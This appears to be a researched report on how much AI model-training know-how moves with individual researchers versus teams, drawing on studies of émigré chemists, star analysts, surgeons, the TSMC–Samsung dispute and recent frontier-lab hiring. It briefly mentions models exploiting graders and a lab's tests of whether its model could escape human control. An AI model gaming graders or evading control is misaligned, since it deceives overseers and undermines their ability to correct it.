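### Chemists who had no choice

The Nazi government came closer to providing one when it dismissed Jewish academics in April 1933. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied what happened to American chemistry afterwards in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those became professionally active in the United States. German and Austrian chemists had patented in 166 technology classes, and the émigrés had patented in 60 of them. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the other 106.

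The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were about to boom in America. To address this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 as a proxy for the émigrés' fields. The chemists had chosen those fields before Hitler took power, so they could not have based the choice on their prospects in America afterwards. In the 2013 draft, this raised the estimate to 71%. Anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of some promising areas, so the simple comparison had probably understated their effect. The estimates fell most when Moser and colleagues allowed for existing trends in each patent class, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

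This is the best evidence in this group that people who move can change what gets invented. The growth came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, and most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive, which differs from the usual picture of a recruit who makes a team better. The growth also took time. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, and their own co-inventors patented more too.

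A frontier lab that hires a rival's researcher usually wants results within months and wants them for itself. The émigrés' main effect was slow and benefited a whole country's chemists, so it is better evidence of whether a country gains from attracting scientists than of what their employers gain. Existing researchers can also lose out. Moser and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because they were competing for the same journal space.

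Moser and colleagues chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they discover. They could not have used patents to study the émigré physicists on the Manhattan Project, whose work was often secret and rarely patented. Frontier AI research is also often secret and rarely patented.

### What companies gain from AI researchers

Baviskar and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by using company accounts as well as patents. They ranked authors in ten subfields of AI by citation record, took roughly the top 0.2% (about 2,000 scientists) and traced more than 30,000 of their graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, 22,000 of them in the United States. They then used career profiles to match these people to publicly traded American companies and counted how many each company had hired since 1990.

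Baviskar and colleagues' main regression relates a company's value added, roughly its sales minus the cost of what it sold, to its capital, workforce, research spending and number of elite graduates. It compares each company with itself over time and allows for changes that affect all companies in a given year. The elasticities for elite graduates run from 0.062 to 0.13. Baviskar and colleagues take this to mean that doubling the number of graduates goes with 6.2% to 13% more value added, but these elasticities imply slightly smaller gains of 4.4% to 9.4%.

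Even the corrected figures seem too large to be the effect of know-how alone. They imply that a company with $10 billion of value added that goes from 10 of these graduates to 20 gains $440 million to $940 million a year, or $44 million to $94 million for each extra person. More likely, companies that hire such people are also improving in other ways. Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for better management or digital investments made at the same time, and that companies expecting to grow may recruit in advance. They found no link between future hires and current productivity, which counts against the simplest version of that worry.

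Some of their other claims fit their numbers poorly. According to the abstract, the effects strengthen over time, but the estimates get smaller with the previous year's count of graduates instead of the current one, falling from 0.102 to 0.087 across all industries. The count is cumulative, so it probably changes too little from one year to the next for this decline to show that know-how loses value with age. They also describe the gains as particularly large in information services, but the estimate there is 0.086, compared with 0.130 in manufacturing.

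Baviskar and colleagues also ran an event study, which compared companies with similar ones over the five years before and after their first AI patent, rather than their first elite hire. Value added was 25% to 30% higher after five years. Companies with more of these graduates do file more AI patents, but this is also a correlation and could have the same explanation as the productivity result. They also cite an earlier study that linked AI recruitment to growth and patents but found no statistically significant effect on productivity.

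The data cover only public companies, so they leave out private AI start-ups. The people studied carried knowledge from universities into companies, not from one lab to another. Value added also doesn't measure how well a company trains models. The estimates are therefore more relevant to a manufacturer deciding whether to hire a machine-learning graduate than to a frontier lab estimating what it would gain by hiring a rival's head of pretraining.

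## What one person can take and what stays with the team

A lab that hires a rival's head of pretraining doesn't get her colleagues or her old employer's code and chips. Some people think exceptional individuals hold most of the know-how, in which case losing the rest hardly matters. Dwarkesh Patel had this view in mind when he asked whether China would have to hire Alec Radford. Others think the know-how depends on groups and their tools, data and working habits, as Liang Wenfeng implied when he called DeepSeek's staff "regular people". The two sides disagree about portability, the share of a person's performance that carries over to a new employer. Researchers have measured it among stock analysts and surgeons, but apparently not among people who train AI models.

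### Routines and knowing who knows what

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, is the best-known statement of the group view. It argues that a company keeps much of its know-how in routines, the recurring patterns of work that its staff carry out together. Each person knows their own part and how to respond to the others, and nobody has to know the whole. At an AI lab, one engineer might test each change to the data on a small model, a second might check the result, and a third might decide whether to try the change on a larger model. An engineer who leaves can describe this sequence to her new employer, but she can't make her new colleagues follow it.

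Psychologists have studied a second kind of group knowledge, called transactive memory, which means knowing who knows what. Members of a team specialise, come to trust each other's expertise and learn whom to ask. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, explain that this arrangement works less well as members leave, because it concerns particular people. A company that relies on routines suffers less when people leave, because the steps of a routine stay the same whoever performs them.

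Argote and Ren give the example of a market research team in which one member handles sampling and data analysis, another writes the questions, and a third runs the survey. If the question-writer moves to a team that expects her to handle sampling as well, she becomes less effective, even though she hasn't forgotten anything.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested the idea by training people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone recalled the procedure and built a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in groups stayed in them, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. From videotapes of the sessions, the researchers concluded that the main reason was transactive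 memory.

Building a radio is much simpler than training a model, and the experiment didn't test people who trained in one group and then moved to another, which would have been closer to a job change. There is also some evidence from real workplaces. Miller's *Shared Experience in Trauma Teams Links Directly to Improved Patient Outcomes* describes a study of hospital trauma teams in which patients did better when their team had a stronger transactive memory.

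This kind of knowledge moves only if several people move together. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of colleagues who may have learned each other's strengths. If m of the n members of a team leave together, the share of pairs that survives is

m(m − 1) / n(n − 1)

One person who leaves a team of ten takes none of its 45 pairs of colleagues. Three people who leave together take 3 pairs, or about 7%, five take 22% and eight take 62%. This calculation is rough because some pairs matter far more than others. A recruiter who knew which three people relied on each other would get more than 7% of the team's shared know-how.

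### Star analysts who changed banks

In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Analysts counted as stars if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the best in their industry, using scores from the fund managers who read analysts' work. Analysts are a good group for studying what one person can take to a new employer, because the employer was most of what changed when they moved. Most of them lived around New York, and they usually covered the same industry for the same clients after changing banks. Groysberg and colleagues also interviewed people on Wall Street, 85% of whom believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

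Analysts' performance fell by an average of about 20% after a move and was still below its old level five years later. That would put portability at roughly 80%, if we take the scores at face value. But the decline varied widely with the type of move. Analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one had the largest decline. Those who moved between similar banks, 57% of the total, did worse for two years and then matched the analysts who had not moved. Those who moved from a small bank to a big one often had no decline, although they did no better than before.

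*Can They Take It With Them?*, a journal article on star analysts, reports that those who moved alone were among the worst affected, while those who moved with teammates had no significant decline in performance in either the short or the long term.

One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues that he had spent three days getting information from a company when his assistant at Merrill would have obtained it in under an hour. He then tried to fill a spreadsheet with industry data that had been readily available at Merrill, but the new bank didn't have it.

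I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 20%, for reasons that matter to any comparison with AI.

 

Banks tend to hire analysts at their peak, and an analyst ranked first can only stay there or fall. The scores also depend on service and accessibility, so part of the decline may come from a weaker sales team rather than worse analysis. Analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them may be unusually good or well supported, which would exaggerate the benefit of moving as a team.

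Groysberg and colleagues concluded that companies can't gain a competitive advantage by hiring stars, but this is a stronger claim than their data support. Fewer than 5% of analysts were stars, and a star working at 80% of her old level may still be better than anyone the bank already had. Share prices fell 0.74% on average when a bank announced such a hire, but that may only mean investors thought the bank had overpaid.

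The differences between moves are more useful to an AI lab than the average. A researcher who moves between two well-equipped labs should lose less than one who joins a start-up with few tools. Even she may need time to adjust, and if she takes two years, as the analysts did, much of what she knew will be out of date. In the earlier example, the hire's list of 16 dead ends loses about two-thirds of its value in that time. She may also leave soon afterward. About 36% of the analysts left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the following two.

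The results favour a lift-out, the hiring of several members of one team together, which lets them bring their working relationships along. A lift-out can still fail if the new employer can't support the group's work. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 chosen colleagues to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left in less than two years because they couldn't rebuild their client business. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 analysts and salespeople from Drexel the same year, lost money and soon asked many of them to leave.

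### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Surgeons who operate at more than one hospital allow a cleaner comparison, because the same person works in different places during the same period. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano made this comparison in a 2006 study of heart surgeons. According to a summary quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done at other hospitals. Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that the reason was familiarity with a particular hospital's assets.

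If practice improved only the surgeon's own skill, it should have improved her results at every hospital where she operates. But doctors may send more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where her results are already improving, so better results could be causing the higher volume there. The finding also concerns recent practice, so it doesn't mean that a surgeon arrives at a new hospital with no skill.

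*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study, covers 71 surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new kind of operation was introduced. Experience of that exact operation improved performance more than experience of related ones, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it. If AI resembles surgery in this respect, a researcher's experience of the exact kind of run her new lab wants is her most valuable, but it also loses the most value when she moves. A single hire would then need time with the new lab's systems before anyone could judge her. A lift-out wouldn't remove that delay if the systems were the problem, since the whole group would have to learn them.

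### Liang Mong-song

The best-known case for the individual view comes from the chip industry. Liang Mong-song spent nearly 20 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and was a key figure in its work on FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that gives better control of the current. According to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*, he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development. CDRinfo reported that he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, which makes logic chips, in July 2011, and that TSMC sued him later that year.

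In January 2015, TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, conceded that his company would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. Outside experts compared the two companies' manufacturing processes for the court. They found that Samsung's process was quite different from TSMC's at 65 nanometres (chip generations are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for later ones). The differences shrank between 45 and 28 nanometres, and the 14- and 16-nanometre FinFET products were even more alike.

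TSMC blamed Liang. According to DV Hardware, the company said he taught a three-hour class to students during his non-compete period and spent the rest of his time "educating" Samsung employees. But Apple's first iPad, on sale in April 2010, already contained a 45-nanometre chip made by Samsung, more than a year before Liang took his post there, so some of the early convergence probably had another cause. Chipmakers buy machines from many of the same suppliers and can take each other's products apart, so similar processes don't prove that one person carried the design across.

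The court rulings were less conclusive than some headlines suggested. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* reported a ruling that Liang had revealed secrets that let Samsung copy TSMC's FinFET processes. Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive* noted that he had earlier won an appeal because a ban violated his right to work. Taiwan's Supreme Court reversed that decision because letting him work at Samsung would badly damage TSMC's competitiveness. That reasoning addresses the harm he could do but doesn't establish how much he contributed to Samsung's progress.

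The court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) adds that the court forbade him to disclose information about TSMC's research staff, to stop Samsung from using it to recruit them. The radio experiment didn't cover this use of transactive memory. Knowing who knows what at TSMC would help little in running a team at Samsung, but it would be very useful for deciding whom to hire next.

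Liang also had expertise that he hadn't gained at TSMC. Business Next describes his graduate work at Berkeley under Hu Chenming, who later became TSMC's chief technology officer and helped bring the FinFET to market. Liang could bring this training to Samsung by himself, along with his experience of what had worked and perhaps some secrets. Samsung supplied the factories, the machines and the engineers.

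In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in volume in 2019 and later produced 7-nanometre ones, without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls kept out of China. In a resignation letter that Chinese media published in December 2020, Liang described leading more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology in about three years, though he ultimately stayed. Success at a second company strengthens the case that he mattered, but both companies were spending heavily before he arrived, and both gave him a senior role.

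### Which training skills travel best

Nobody seems to have measured how well model-training skills carry over when someone changes employers. The ordering below is a judgment based on evidence from other professions and engineers' accounts of their own training runs.

| Skill | What one person can take | What stays behind | Likely portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser choices | Sensible defaults, warning signs, a feel for which settings to change together | Test results for a particular model and set of chips | High |
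| Evaluation practice | Suspicion of easy high scores, knowledge of how models exploit graders | Private tests, graders and records of past models | Fairly high |
| Data judgment | An eye for bad data, memory of which filters and mixes worked | The data, trained classifiers and comparison runs | Medium |
| Cluster operation | A list of common faults and the order in which to check for them | Monitoring software, colleagues on call, experience of those machines | Fairly low |
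| Internal tooling | The overall design and the reasons for it | The code and the people who maintain it | Low |

Yi Tay's account of Reka supports both ends of this ordering. His instincts about settings seem to have served him well there, but they didn't help him predict which rented cluster would fail. The know-how in the first row that moves with a researcher is mostly judgment, since the numbers go out of date quickly.

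Judgment about training data is harder to assign to either the person or the team. A researcher who had worked on Llama 3 could have described its filter for repeated lines to a new employer in one sentence. But the researcher couldn't have brought the trained classifiers, so the new team would have had to train its own.

Evaluation may be the skill where people most underestimate what a single hire can contribute. If her colleagues listen, one researcher who refuses to believe a suspiciously good score can raise a whole lab's standards, as the Moscow physicist did in Glasgow.

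The order of what is easiest to take would be almost the reverse for a thief, who can copy code but not a feel for optimiser settings. A lab worried about departures should therefore protect different things from one worried about theft.

A recruiter's needs also depend on what it already has. A lab with reliable clusters and good tools but disappointing models may gain a lot from one person with better judgment about settings or tests. A company that has only money and chips needs people who can build the tools and run the machines, and would probably do better to hire several who have worked together. This may be one reason AI companies make deals to acquire whole teams.

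### What contributor lists show

The contributor lists at the end of model reports give some idea of how labs divide this work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is unusually specific. It names separate leads for throughput, uptime and stability, hardware correctness, and finding and processing data, and has a heading for "training run babysitting". Several of the skills in the table therefore belonged to different people, so a rival that hired only the data lead would still have lacked the person who kept the hardware running.

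Later author lists are often longer and less informative. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists data annotators and business and compliance staff as well as researchers and engineers, and marks those who have since left.

A contributor list with 3,000 names does not show that 3,000 people share the know-how. Labs use these lists to give credit, and they set their own thresholds for inclusion. Meta's Llama 3 report, which lists names alphabetically, counts people as core contributors if they worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and as contributors if they worked on it for at least a fifth. Because these thresholds are based on time, the report would list someone who did a routine task for the whole project as a core contributor but might omit someone who found a fatal bug during a week's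 visit.

Short lists can also mislead. Five engineers ran the OPT training job, but they relied on hardware, software and earlier research that many others had produced. A job title also doesn't show whether anyone else could have done the job. A lead for hardware correctness might have three capable deputies or none, and this would become clear only when she left.

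## Hiring between AI labs and the labs founded by leavers

Labs founded by people who left other labs are a fairly hard test of how much know-how people can take with them. The founders have their own judgment and any colleagues who join them, but they must write new code, collect new data and find chips. If they soon train a model close to the best of its day, either they brought most of what mattered with them or anyone with enough money could have got it elsewhere. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is a different test, because Meta already had chips, data and code and was looking for people.

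### Five labs that leavers founded

In the table, a competitive model is one that came close to the best general models available at the time. For some of these labs, the date is a matter of opinion.

| Lab | Founders' main earlier employers | Founded | Money or compute | Time to a competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | $124 million in its first large round | About 2 years to Claude, 3 to Claude 3 Opus |
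| xAI | Google DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | March 2023 | A cluster of about 100,000 chips in 2024 | Just under 2 years, to Grok 3 |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind, Meta | April 2023 | €105 million in its first round | 5 months to a strong small model, about 10 to Mistral Large |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, start-up investing | June 2024 | About $8 billion by mid-2026 | No model by August 2026 |
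| Thinking Machines | Mainly OpenAI | February 2025 | About $2 billion in its first round | First model after 17 months, below the frontier |

Mistral is the best evidence that know-how moves with researchers. Arthur Mensch had worked on an influential study of scaling laws at DeepMind, and his two co-founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Within five months of founding Mistral, they released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size in Mistral's own tests. A team of newcomers would probably have needed longer. But DeepMind had published the scaling study and Meta had published a detailed paper on Llama, so newcomers could have read much of what the founders knew. The founders' advantage may have mostly been avoiding false starts, like the ten or so that took up the OPT team's first month.

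Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, took two years to release a public model. It could have done so sooner, because it had a version of Claude in 2022 that it chose not to release. xAI also took about two years, and it released Grok 3 only after Elon Musk had built one of the largest clusters in the world. By then, both companies had grown well beyond a few leavers with a good idea. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) put Anthropic's valuation at around $60 billion and xAI's at about $51 billion.

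Thinking Machines has had a harder time. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it with several former colleagues, and it grew to around 130 people. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, the first model it had trained entirely from scratch. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 41, the best of any American open-weight model. The Decoder noted that it still trailed the best Chinese ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* reports that in tests of whether the model might escape human control, its abilities were "materially below frontier capabilities".

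The shortfall may have more to do with compute than with know-how. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per active parameter per token. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives its training data as 45 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier. The estimate is crude because it leaves out reinforcement learning and counts images and sound as text. But if it is roughly right, the shortfall is only weak evidence that Inkling's makers lack skill. Leading the American open-weight models with so little compute might even count in their favour, though techniques that everyone had by 2026 could also explain that result.

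Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, or about $160 million per employee, but has released no model, product or paper in more than two years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the amount raised at $7 billion. FutureSearch put the chance of SSI showing anything in 2026 at 8%.

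SSI had not been trying to release anything, so its lack of releases isn't clearly a failure. Fortune (2024) quoted its founders' promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even investors had seen little of its research. Outsiders can't judge SSI's success because they don't know whether it has trained a very good model or none.

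The later founders also faced a harder task, since the best models of 2026 take far more compute than those of 2023. Choosing five famous names also biases the sample toward success. Inflection, which two DeepMind veterans co-founded in 2022, lost both of them and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes labs too new to judge. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence with a $1.1 billion seed round, and Jeff Dean left Google with three colleagues in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop.

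### Whom Meta hired, and who left

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. That summer its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. He had recruited Wang as part of a $14 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI.

In late June, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired four researchers from OpenAI: Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team. Gross, the SSI co-founder, was also about to join Meta, as was Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Meta then recruited heavily from Thinking Machines. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* cites a Business Insider report that Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members, including its co-founder Andrew Tulloch. Meta also recruited people from Apple, including Haoxuan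 You, whose move Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) reported in January.

The best-known pay figure comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who claimed that Meta, a competitor, had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even larger pay packages. Altman had a reason to make the offers look excessive, and staff may have turned them down or negotiated different terms. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said that Anthropic would not match such sums because doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

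A company that spends heavily on compute can rationally offer recruits $100 million each for small improvements in how it uses that compute, so such offers don't prove that the recruits knew anything extraordinary. Suppose Meta paid 50 people that much, or $5 billion in total, and spent $200 billion on data centres and chips. The recruits would repay their cost if they made that equipment 2.5% more productive. Hiring them also keeps them away from Meta's rivals.

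Two of the recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, The Decoder (2025) reported in August. Zhao reportedly came close to leaving as well, and four people familiar with the matter said Meta responded by naming him chief AI scientist. Meta's spokesman replied that Zhao had co-founded the unit and held a leading role from the start.

The campaign may also have led Meta to lose some of the know-how it already had. TipRanks summarised a Business Insider report that at least eight people had left the unit within two months of its announcement. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure. Meta called some attrition normal. If skill at running clusters and maintaining tools stays mostly with the team, these departures could have hurt Meta more than the two researchers' quick return to OpenAI. However, Meta went on to train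 good models without them.

Tulloch stayed at Meta longer. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he had delayed leaving until the company had launched its new models and assistant. Gross was still at Meta in November, but in a role not directly involved in model training. According to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026), he was helping to lead Meta Compute, which plans how the company obtains and allocates computing capacity.

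### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after the first wave of hiring. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as a first step in a plan to train progressively larger models. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave the fourth version, Muse Spark 1.3, a score of 62 on its Intelligence Index at the strongest setting, which only Meta's partners could use at the time. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher, according to the Artificial Analysis post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

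On 12 October, Meta launched two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* gives Muse Wonder Full 56 on the same index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and the smaller Muse Wonder scored 52. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 in September but scored only 53 in October, so the scale must have changed in between, and the drop from 62 to 56 isn't a decline.

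These index scores are better evidence than the rest of Meta's launch material, which included a "Personal Superintelligence Index" that Muse Wonder Full led. The model came behind both Opus 5.5 and Astra on a health benchmark. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) notes that Meta's claims of an advantage still needed independent testing. Meta's previous models "fell flat in Silicon Valley", according to *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026), but the company had a model close to the best within about 15 months of starting to hire.

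The hires may deserve the credit, since Meta was the same company before and after and they were the most visible change. They also arrived in favourable conditions, as several had worked together at OpenAI, Meta was well equipped, and Zuckerberg put newcomers in charge, as Samsung had done with its Korean-American engineers. Nine months is short compared with the two years that star analysts needed to recover after moving between similar banks.

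But Meta changed much else at the same time. Griffin reports that Meta committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, and it trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. More compute should have produced a better model even with the old team. Public knowledge had also advanced. DeepSeek released R1 only a few months before Llama 4 came out, so Meta had little time to learn from it, whereas the Muse team had more than a year to study R1 and the work that followed.

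Meta also started its hiring campaign just after an unusually bad result, Llama 4. Llama 3 had been close to the best models of 2024, by Meta's own tests. If Llama 4 did badly partly by chance, some recovery was likely whoever was in charge, just as an analyst hired at her peak is likely to do worse afterwards. A fair comparison would need a company like Meta, with the same chips but without the new hires.

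Fortune (2026) pointed out in January that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had made models competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without competing for the same talent pool. Famous hires are therefore not necessary to build a competitive model. Thinking Machines' experience suggests that they aren't sufficient either, at least without a great deal of compute.

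Meta's recovery counts against a strong version of the group view, in which only long-established teams hold frontier know-how. If that were true, a unit assembled from several rival labs, with frequent departures, should have needed years to become productive. Either individuals brought enough of the know-how with them, or Meta's remaining staff and tools supplied the rest, or the part that individuals did not bring was never very large.

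### People who keep moving

Thinking Machines lost people to OpenAI as well as to Meta. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI, and within days there were reports that Lia Guy was going there too. Someone who returns after a year already knows many of her colleagues and much of the code, so she should be useful sooner than a new hire. She also brings back whatever she learned while away, including what failed at the rival lab.

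Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported in August that Metz had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. In about 18 months he had gone from helping to start Thinking Machines to OpenAI and then to Meta. Joshua Gross, an engineer who helped build Thinking Machines' first product, had worked at Meta and OpenAI before co-founding the start-up, and he also returned to Meta. Thinking Machines in turn hired its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, from Meta.

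So much movement should make each further hire less valuable. If every leading lab has hired from every other in the past year, they probably know about many of the same failed approaches, and a new hire mostly adds what her last employer learned recently.

Nobody has a reliable count of these moves. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) lists 68 between January 2025 and August 2026, with 29 people joining Meta. Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026), produced by the same automated service, lists 46 in almost the same period, with 19 people joining Meta. The two reports cover somewhat different sets of labs, and both depend on which departures reach the press, so lists like these are useful for little more than finding names.

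### Who gains people and who keeps them

Two companies have tried to measure these flows with public career information. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks employment profiles. Zeki Data, a British data company, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and gave its results to Nolan.

| Lab | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired per departure, 2025 | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure |
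|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 for all of Google | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% for the whole company | 2.07 | 3 in 2025 |

The first two columns of figures come from SignalFire and the last from Zeki. SignalFire (2025) defines retention as the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who stayed through their second year. For Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, that means people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. The figures cover all staff, including lawyers and recruiters. They also predate Meta's campaign and can't isolate Meta's AI staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list them separately from the rest of the company (SignalFire, 2026). They therefore don't show how long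 the new unit's researchers stay.

The two sources' hiring ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. Part of the gap must come from differences in whom each source counts, and public profiles tend to lag behind real moves. Both sources rank the three labs they both measured in 2025 in the same order. But a high ratio mostly reflects growth. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. A lab that more than doubles every year will hire many people for each one it loses, even if its staff are just as likely to leave as staff elsewhere.

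SignalFire and Zeki both found that people moved towards Anthropic. SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. In Zeki's data, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini models, went to OpenAI the same week.

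Zeki also describes a net loss of language-model expertise at DeepMind, because specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people leaving and only 15.6% of those joining. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may be shrinking while their number grows, and the figures don't show whether the new specialists are as experienced as those who left.

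Anthropic attracts the most people from its rivals and its Opus 5.5 leads the index, but its success could easily have caused the hiring rather than resulted from it. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and partly for large cash offers or shares in companies about to go public. Researchers who want to work on the best models, with plenty of chips and valuable stock, will join labs that are already succeeding. Labs with good models would then hire more researchers from rivals even if those researchers brought no useful know-how.

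Losing people doesn't necessarily make a lab worse, either. DeepMind has lost many well-known people, yet Gemini 4 Argon caught up with GPT-6 Astra in October. Some of them left too late to influence that model, so the full effect may not be visible yet.

DeepMind's secrecy may have encouraged some researchers to leave. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically important research, to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's record on hiring and keeping people got worse at about the same time, and his researchers think the rules put off scientists who wanted to publish. Meta's offers arrived in the same year, so the timing is only suggestive. But if Zeki's researchers are right, rules meant to keep research from competitors also led some of the people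 who produced it to join those competitors.

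## Deals that move whole teams

A lab that hires a rival's researchers one at a time leaves most of their team's shared know-how behind. Star analysts who changed employers kept more of their performance when teammates moved with them. Since 2024, the largest technology companies have acquired AI teams in roughly this way through reverse acquihires, in which a buyer hires a company's key people and licenses its technology while the company stays legally separate. People, code and working habits can then move together, so these deals are a useful test of what a team can still do under a new employer.

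### How the deal works

The best-documented case is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal and describes it in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. Two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, became chief executive and chief scientist of the Microsoft AI division. Each person resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer, and Microsoft told the CMA that it had not required a minimum number of people to accept.

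Microsoft also signed several agreements with Inflection. It took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the newly hired engineers for technical help during a transition.

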